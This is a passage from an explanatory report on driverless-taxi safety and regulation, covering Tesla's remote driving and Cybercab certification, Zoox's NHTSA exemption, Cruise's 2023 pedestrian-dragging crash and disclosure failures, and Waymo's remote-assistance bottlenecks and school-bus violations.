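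This is remote driving in SAE's sense. Most developers told the senator that their staff cannot do this at all. The speed limits reduce the danger considerably. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car travels about four and a half feet in that time, which is still enough to hit a child standing just in front of it. At 44 mph, about the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, it travels nearly 20 feet.

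Because of the same limits, remote staff can do the work of a recovery crew but not that of a safety driver. They cannot take control of a car that is about to run a red light at 35 mph, and Tesla wrote that they do not connect to cars at will. When Tesla took the employee out of the car, it removed the only person who could have braked at traffic speed.

Tesla did not answer Senator Edward J. Markey's questions about how often staff intervene, how long the signal takes, whether remote assistance had contributed to any crash, or how many cars each person covers. It said that some answers would reveal trade secrets and offered to discuss other ways of addressing his concerns. None of the seven developers disclosed how often its staff intervene. Markey's office finds Tesla's silence especially concerning because Tesla's staff can drive the cars, which is a reasonable distinction. Tesla says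 remote driving is rare, and it could support that claim by publishing how often it happens.

### A car without a brake pedal

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. On the same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the company had certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency estimated that the inquiry covered 1,000 vehicles, though only a few dozen were on the streets at launch.

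In Europe, a carmaker needs official approval of a model before selling it. In the United States, the maker itself certifies that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards if it has doubts. A maker may not legally issue the certificate if it has reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect, as Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) explains.

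Regulators wrote many of the standards when every car had a driver, so they specified equipment for a driver to use. The brake standard, number 135, requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". Other standards cover mirrors, the gear display, dashboard warning lights, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. These rules cover how a human controls the car or learns what it is doing, but not whether software can drive it.

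On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) sets out two ways Tesla might defend its certificate, and the requests cover both.

The wording of the brake standard makes it difficult for Tesla to argue that a rule about a driver's controls does not apply to a car with no driver. NHTSA has said publicly that a maker could not certify a vehicle that lacks a foot brake. In June 2026 the agency proposed changing the standard for vehicles with automated driving systems. It would have less reason to do that if it thought the existing standard already allowed cars without a foot brake.

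Tesla might instead have certified the car with a steering wheel and pedals temporarily attached. Some Cybercabs have them. According to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, Tesla's guide for emergency crews describes those cars as usually engineering or test vehicles that operate at level 2. But federal law also forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment, so removing the controls before putting the cars into service could be a separate violation.

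Tesla's argument is not public. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company asked for eight more weeks to reply, got until 30 October, and then marked its whole reply as confidential business information. NHTSA's chief counsel can reject the confidentiality claim or require a public version. Tesla has said publicly that the Cybercab "is engineered to be the safest car on the road", according to *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (Protos, 2026). That may be true, but it does not address whether the car has a part that the rules require.

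Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* quotes Michael Brooks, director of the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, who sees no reasonable interpretation under which the car complies. NHTSA had announced no finding by early November. Brooks looks right about the brake standard, judging by its published wording, although Tesla's confidential reply could contain an argument that outsiders haven't considered.

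The one remaining way to move a Cybercab on the spot is through its touchscreen. The emergency guide says that police or fire crews can do this once a camera on the outside of the car has verified who they are. This helps when a car is blocking a fire engine, but it doesn't help a passenger in the seconds before a crash.

### Zoox's exemption

Zoox, owned by Amazon, also builds a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It too began by certifying its own vehicle, and NHTSA opened an inquiry. The inquiry ended in August 2025, when Zoox received an exemption for demonstration rides and had to remove or cover every claim that its vehicles fully met the federal standards. That month it also applied for another exemption to operate commercially.

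NHTSA granted this exemption in July 2026, the first such approval for paid rides in a vehicle built without human controls. The agency had to determine that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the waived standards. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) lists these standards, which cover the brake pedal and mirrors as well as the windscreen wipers, defrosters and sun visors that a driver, but not a passenger, needs in order to see out.

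The exemption runs for two years and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops in the road, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. It may not sell the vehicles to the public, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August. In California it still needed permits from two state agencies, Levin noted in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. Meanwhile, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because they might fail to detect heavy smoke.

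Tesla did not apply for an exemption. Its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said that the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year would not apply to the Cybercab, which is correct if the car meets every standard. By self-certifying the car, Tesla also avoided the wait for approval and the special conditions that Zoox accepted. NHTSA therefore has less control over Tesla than over Zoox, although Tesla has the larger fleet and more ambitious plans.

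However, the exemption does not prove that Zoox's software drives well. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's systems exceeded the performance the waived standards require, but the agency still wanted to ensure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems, though Morrison expects the first before the end of the Trump administration. Until then, Tesla could win the argument about the pedal without anyone in government having tested how the Cybercab drives.

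### Selling the Cybercab to the public

Tesla has kept expanding during the inquiry. On 13 November it began taking orders from invited private customers at $29,990, plus $299 a month for a subscription that the car needs in order to drive. It expected to deliver the first cars in Austin in December. Owners may use the car only in Tesla's service areas in Texas and Florida, and may not earn money from it. On 19 November Tesla extended its own Cybercab service to Dallas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the same week that it also planned a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals.

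Selling the Cybercab to private owners makes a mistake about whether it meets the standards more expensive to fix. Tesla can correct many faults with software updates, but it cannot add a brake pedal that way. If NHTSA found that the Cybercab did not comply and ordered a recall, Tesla might have to refit the cars or buy them back, unless the agency first changed the rule or granted an exemption.

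Cars without controls also change who can be blamed for a crash. In the Benavides case, the jury put two-thirds of the fault on a driver who had taken his eyes off the road. The owner of a Cybercab has no duty to watch the road and could do little if he saw a hazard. He might still be at fault for neglecting the maintenance Tesla requires. Otherwise, when the software makes a mistake, Tesla will find it much harder to argue that a reckless driver caused the crash.

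## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a crash with nobody in the car

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), operated cars in San Francisco that still had a steering wheel and pedals but no human driver. It began driverless rides there in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its empty taxis hit a pedestrian whom another driver had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath.

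In January, Cruise (2024) released two reports on the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Cruise commissioned both reports and blacked out parts of Exponent's to protect confidential information.

### The collision

The taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the taxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Nissan's driver fled.

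The taxi's software tracked the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her, then repeatedly lost track of her. It began to brake a quarter of a second before the taxi hit her, because there was something in the road ahead, but slowed the car only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan had already been consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

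Cruise said in its summary that the taxi "unavoidably struck her". Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but calculated that the taxi could have stopped in time by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent also says in its summary that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the taxi needed to brake.

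In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2024) also criticises the taxi for more than doubling its speed earlier, while the woman was crossing its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Under California's vehicle code, drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down. The Nissan's driver bears most of the blame for the first injuries, but slowing down would have given the taxi more time to respond to what followed.

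### Why the car moved again

The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping a second time.

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay in place after some collisions, and to pull over out of traffic after others. According to the recall document NHTSA published, the choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the impact seemed.

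The software worked out the point of impact from where it had been tracking the object just beforehand. By then the woman was on the ground close to the bumper, and the car's body blocked its lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) from detecting anything but one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

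A mistake on the car's digital map then made things worse. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have met the requirement to pull over by staying put. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software treated the spot as unacceptable and the taxi drove on to find another. The system needed the woman's location. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed its response, since after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

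The software never detected that the taxi was dragging someone. It stopped the car because her body's resistance made one wheel turn out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over usually makes sense after a minor bump, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise's cars had already obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco by stopping in the street. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

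Pulling over gets a car out of traffic but could drag someone trapped underneath, so neither pulling over nor staying put is safe after every collision. The better choice depends on where everyone is, and a collision can damage or block the sensors that would detect this. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. This would sometimes hold up traffic unnecessarily, but checking that nobody is underneath is worth a few seconds' delay. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that Cruise said would have kept the taxi still in this crash.

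### What a person in the car would have known

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver could have seen the Nissan hit the woman and seen her land in the road ahead. When she disappeared below the bonnet and the front wheel went over something, the driver would have realised she was under the car.

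After the software lost track of her, it did not infer that a person who had been a few feet away must still be nearby. One of the taxi's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them.

Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise removed safety drivers too early. The Tempe crash shows that a safety driver may not be watching the road, but even one looking at a phone would have felt this impact. The dragging lasted about seven seconds, so a safety driver could very probably have braked and cut it short, even if not soon enough to prevent the first few feet.

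### The remote staff in Arizona

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona who helped cars when needed but did not watch each one continuously. They connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, with a slight delay on the video. By then the car was already pulling over on its own, and they gave it no input until it had stopped for the second time.

A Cruise employee interviewed the assistants on 10 and 12 October. According to the employee's notes, one had seen the woman thrown onto the taxi's bonnet and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts, because one contractor declined an interview and the other did not reply.

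If the notes are right, people working for Cruise had evidence of the dragging almost immediately, but it did not reach the managers handling the crisis. The remote assistance team described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise did not raise it to the highest category for two hours. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they told the remote staff through the car to keep it still, which the staff could do.

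The crash also drew attention to how much help Cruise's cars needed on ordinary trips. In November 2023 the New York Times, citing people familiar with the company's operations, reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had about 1.5 operations staff for every vehicle. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that its cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time. He said the mileage figure counted every request for help, including many that the car resolved before anyone looked at the request. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

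These figures can all be true, because they measure different things. A car that needs help 3 percent of the time takes up less than two minutes of an assistant's attention per hour. But if cars average 10 mph and request help every 2.5 to 5 miles, an assistant covering 15 to 20 of them gets a request every 45 seconds to two minutes.

The figure of 1.5 workers per car is the most useful for judging how much labour Cruise had saved, provided it includes the people who cleaned, charged and recovered the cars. Keeping an ordinary taxi on the road all day and night takes at least three drivers on eight-hour shifts, so 1.5 workers would still be a saving, though a far smaller one than the ratio of remote assistants to cars suggests. But the 1.5 estimate came from unnamed insiders, and Cruise was defending its product when it gave its own figures.

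### What Cruise showed and told regulators

With no employee in the taxi, Cruise's managers had to work out what had happened from recordings and staff elsewhere. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the taxi had driven forward with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company's first meetings with officials that day.

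Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed the taxi and did not mention the Nissan. They decided not to correct the company's public statement. Well into the afternoon, press staff told reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and showed them a video that left out the dragging. The public first learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician.

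Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. Staff called this letting the video "speak for itself". In a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the taxi's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody mentioned it to the agency at the briefing. The video kept freezing because of a poor internet connection, and the employee playing it paused at the impact and never resumed.

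| Officials | What they saw or heard on 3 October | When Cruise supplied the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Interrupted video; no mention of the dragging | The same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Disputed video; no mention of the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | Telephone call; no mention of the dragging | 19 October |
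| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | Full video, played several times | Shown in the meeting |

The DMV says the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the computer was inconclusive. Cruise and the utilities commission also disagree about whether the company offered to show the video during their call.

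At their meeting with Cruise, city officials learned that the car had stopped and then moved again, which the other regulators missed. The video played properly, and when a fire department official asked about the second movement, Cruise's staff confirmed it and answered further questions. The DMV later said it learned about the second movement from another agency.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, although federal rules required the company to describe events before, during and after the crash. That omission is harder to blame on a bad connection. A paralegal drafted both reports. Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director were supposed to approve the first, and there is no evidence that any lawyer reviewed the second. Cruise added the missing information to its third report in November, after GM pressed it to.

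The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. The firm thought it implausible that Cruise would send NHTSA the full video while trying to hide the same facts from the DMV. This is a good argument about the meetings, although two employees said they had heard that a colleague who briefed the DMV was relieved the agency had not noticed the dragging. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators.

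An employee in the taxi could have told the police that night that it had dragged the woman, but nobody was aboard. The Nissan's driver had fled, the woman was badly hurt, and bystanders had only a partial view. The police let Cruise take the car away rather than impound it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. To find out exactly what the taxi had done, regulators needed Cruise to hand over complete recordings and point out the important parts.

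Human drivers are not always candid either, and Vasquez's account of what she was looking at in Tempe did not match the data. The taxi's recordings were much more precise than any driver's memory, but Cruise controlled them. It decided which clip to show, when to send the full version and whether to explain it. A regulator can rely less on the company by requiring it to hand over unedited recordings promptly and by punishing companies that withhold safety information, as British law now does.

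### Penalties and the end of the taxi service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the company's failure to disclose the second movement and concern that its cars could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Koopman considers the poor communication, more than the crash itself, the main reason Cruise had to stop. Cruise might well have kept more goodwill by being open, but the DMV would still have had its safety concern.

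Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers, but within days it paused driverless operations everywhere. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, Vogt resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24 percent. GM, too, blamed poor leadership for the mishandling and hoped that admitting it would help return the cars to the road, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024).

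The fines were small for a company of GM's size. Cruise paid the utilities commission $112,500 after first offering $75,000. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million under a consent order, which is a negotiated settlement. The order also required Cruise to report more about its operations. Cruise separately settled with the injured woman, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million.

In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its report to NHTSA. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes the offence as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation. That admission is difficult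 to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

Under the three-year agreement, prosecutors deferred the case on condition that Cruise cooperated and sent them annual reports. They credited the company for its internal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. RetailWire's *GM’s Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024) adds that Cruise had to set up a safety compliance programme.

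In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved Cruise's technical work to driver assistance for privately owned cars. The crash was therefore only one reason Cruise's taxi service ended, but the suspension had kept its driverless taxis off San Francisco's streets for more than a year while competitors expanded.

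## Waymo's remote assistants and the school buses

Cruise said it had one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo has one for about every 43. Its assistants answer questions sent by the cars, usually in seconds, so a small staff can support thousands of taxis. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent more questions than the staff could answer promptly. Three weeks later an assistant answered a question wrongly, and a car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

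### How a car asks for help

Waymo explained the process to Senator Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026, which his office published with Interiano's reply for Aurora. A car's software sends a request to the assistants, whom Waymo calls agents, when it encounters something ambiguous, and it may send one even when it could confidently proceed. The agents do not watch the cars for trouble. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to providing a path around an obstacle.

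Waymo's system then assigns the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agents work as a pool, so the same person may help cars in several cities within an hour. The agent reviews the situation, enters an answer and returns to the pool. Waymo says this takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the signal takes to travel.

The car still controls its own driving while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone responds. If an answer arrives, the software can use it, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path. A car that loses its connection should keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

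A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. Its members can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, a much narrower power than Tesla's staff have. According to Waymo's letter, nobody has used this power outside training. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the state ordered Waymo off its freeways on 17 November 2026, which makes the power less useful there.

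After a collision, an alert should reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms what happened. In its letter, Waymo does not explain how the car would first rule out that someone is trapped underneath, as the woman in the Cruise crash was.

### About 43 cars for each agent

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day as the letter, said that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, supporting some 3,000 cars that together drove over 4 million miles a week. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

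These figures give about 43 cars for each agent on duty. Four million miles a week averages about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 for each agent on duty. The agents can give each car an average of 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night would take about 300 people working 40-hour weeks. Waymo also employs or contracts mechanics, electricians and depot staff, and describes the agents as a relatively small part of its workforce, so the ratio of 43 to 1 overstates how much labour it has saved.

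If each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, the same figures imply that the whole pool could give at most 8,400 answers an hour (120 per agent), or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. This maximum assumes that agents work without a pause and that any free agent can handle any request. It would double if answers took 15 seconds. It is not an estimate of how often Waymo's cars ask for help, and they could send requests more often than this because they resolve most of them without an answer.

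At a San Francisco hearing in March, Waymo repeated its figure of about 70 agents on duty. The fleet has since grown. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reported in November that 2,895 cars were nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owned, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. According to an October headline in Claims Journal, Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 cars. At February's ratio of agents to cars, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo probably intends to manage with fewer, because it says its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves.

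### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey put the same questions to seven developers. Their letters and follow-up answers allow a partial comparison.

| Company | One-way signal delay, milliseconds | Where remote staff work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | US |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; 500 at worst | Michigan | US |
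| Motional | 300 from the car; 80 to the car | Nevada | US, except a few staff with disabilities |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | US |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | US |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff; 250 for staff abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States | US |

Markey's office treats the longer communication delay to assistants in the Philippines as a safety risk. Waymo replies that remote assistance is not for avoiding collisions, which the car must do alone. Waymo has the stronger argument. An answer takes several seconds anyway, so another tenth of a second hardly matters when a car has stopped to wait for guidance about a road closure. Markey's office itself notes that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous, and the warning it cites about 300-millisecond delays concerns remote driving.

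Its complaint about licences is more serious. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a local licence but not an American one, although they may have to answer questions that depend on American traffic law. Waymo says it teaches them the road rules of the places they serve and retrains every agent twice a year. It also measures how often agents answer correctly. Publishing those results for each centre would show whether the overseas staff make more mistakes.

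In 2025 the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. Such an audit checks training and procedures, and the public cannot learn from it how many of the assistants' answers are wrong.

Motional came closest to disclosing how often its staff help its cars. It reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, but this doesn't show how often the interactions occur. Waymo said disclosing its request rate would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also listed ratios of operators to vehicles among its trade secrets, although the same letter includes the two numbers needed to calculate the average ratio.

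### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. A "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting at junctions for answers.

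Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., the company told The Voice of San Francisco. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car in person. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, records that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

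The power cut removed the main advantage of a shared pool. On an ordinary day, cars in different cities run into trouble independently, so a busy minute in Phoenix will often coincide with a quiet one in Atlanta. Suppose again that answers average 30 seconds and that the 70 agents are busy 90 percent of the time. The standard formula for a queue with random arrivals gives an average wait of just over one second. That formula no longer applies when one event makes hundreds of cars request help at once. The queue then grows for as long as requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, and every car in it may be blocking a road.

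Here is how long the last car would wait if 800 asked at the same moment:

| Agents free to answer | Time per answer | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 seconds | About 6 minutes |
| 70 | 2 minutes | About 23 minutes |
| 35 | 2 minutes | About 46 minutes |

These are illustrations, because Waymo has not published how many agents were free that night or how long they took. They suggest that a simple shortage of agents cannot be the whole explanation. If all 7,000 crossings had fallen within one hour and each had needed an answer, the total would still have been under the ceiling of 8,400. Either answers took far longer than 30 seconds, or few agents could take these requests, or the cars also sent many requests about other things, such as the traffic jams around them.

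In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated that another possible cause was a poor system for ranking and assigning requests, which can lead to compounding delays. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could have cleared a taxi to go while it was still blocked. Koopman reached a similar view in Fortune (2025), calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

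CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause, that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo describes slow answers and doesn't mention lost connections. If the network did fail for some cars, they should have pulled over by themselves, as CBS reports most did.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This reduces requests, but only in emergencies that engineers have anticipated. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes taxis out of service if necessary, which should work whatever the cause. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup staff for mass failures. They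 would have little to do on most days, and paying them would use up some of the saving from removing drivers.

San Francisco has few powers over driverless taxis because California's state agencies regulate them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told one of these agencies in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The company called the number of stoppages a trade secret until a judge reprimanded it. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state for stricter rules during major events and emergencies after Waymo cars were caught in gridlock on 4 July 2026.

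### Requests for help and the claim of autonomy

Markey's office argues that cars that often need help still rely heavily on people, and that this undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo says the raw number of requests is immaterial because its cars send them out of caution and resolve most of them without human help.

Waymo has one agent for every 43 cars, so each car can use at most about 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour on average, however many requests it sends. The number of requests is therefore less important as a measure of labour than Markey's office suggests. Waymo has clearly removed most of the work of driving.

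But a car can use very little labour and still depend on it. A car that asks for help once a month but cannot move until somebody answers is more dependent than one that asks every mile but could manage without an answer. Markey had also asked what share of requests led a person to change the car's plan. That would be a much better measure of dependence, but no company supplied the figure.

The power cut showed that some of Waymo's cars could not manage without an answer from a remote assistant. Smith says that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, its system is arguably level 3 rather than level 4. Waymo has a defence, because under SAE's definition a stop in a lane can count as a minimal risk condition. Smith wants SAE to set a minimum standard for such stops. The 40-minute ambulance delay is a good reason to do so, since a stopped car can endanger other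 people even when its passengers are safe.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymo cars driving past such buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

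NHTSA opened an investigation in October after news reports that a Waymo car had driven round a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on 22 September, the car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then steered round the front and drove down the other side, past the stop arm, while students were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

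Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November. In one, a student had just walked in front of the car and was still crossing the road. Austin found so many partly because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars, whereas Atlanta relied on witnesses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

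Waymo refused the school district's request to stop, which would have meant losing more than eight hours of service each school day. Its reluctance is understandable, but Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or steered them away from buses, whose positions appear in online tracking apps. Avoiding the buses would have disrupted service far less, and Waymo controls where all its cars go.

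### A recall by software update

When a manufacturer finds a safety defect in the United States, it must notify NHTSA and fix the defect free of charge. This is called a recall, and owners usually take their cars to a garage for the repair. Waymo can replace the software itself, and because it owns its whole fleet, it had no other owners to notify. It installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, without having to take any car off the road, and filed the recall, covering 3,067 cars, on 10 December.

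NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The company had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way. Cruise's taxi had made a similar mistake. The recall update made staying stopped for the bus take priority.

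Waymo linked 12 citations to this defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The defect cannot explain every case, because Atlanta's reports began in May, months before the faulty release. Violations also continued after the update. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December Austin had a twentieth case, which came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

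The cars already had the new software, so the recall did nothing further to protect children. It was useful because it required Waymo to state the cause publicly and allowed NHTSA to check later whether the remedy had worked.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

In Austin on 12 January 2026, the Waymo car that an agent in Michigan misinformed was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the next lane, and a fourth passed in the Waymo car's direction before the agent answered. After the agent replied "No" to the question about active signals, the Waymo car passed the bus too, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, including the Waymo car.

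The other motorists' behaviour supports Waymo's argument that people often break this law, but it does not excuse the agent, whose answer led a car that was waiting correctly to become the sixth vehicle to break it. This failure also differed from the one behind the recall. A rule that keeps a car still while a bus's signals are active does not help if the car accepts an agent's answer that they are off. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm such an answer, though the car would then wait a few more seconds beside the bus.

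Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether the agent had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The episode is weak evidence for either concern, because the agent worked at one of Waymo's American centres, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still. The episode better supports the office's other criticism, that companies are too confident their cars will reject bad advice.

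Two days later another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route in Austin. The NTSB is investigating both events and the earlier ones, but has not yet determined a probable cause.

### Whether the fix worked

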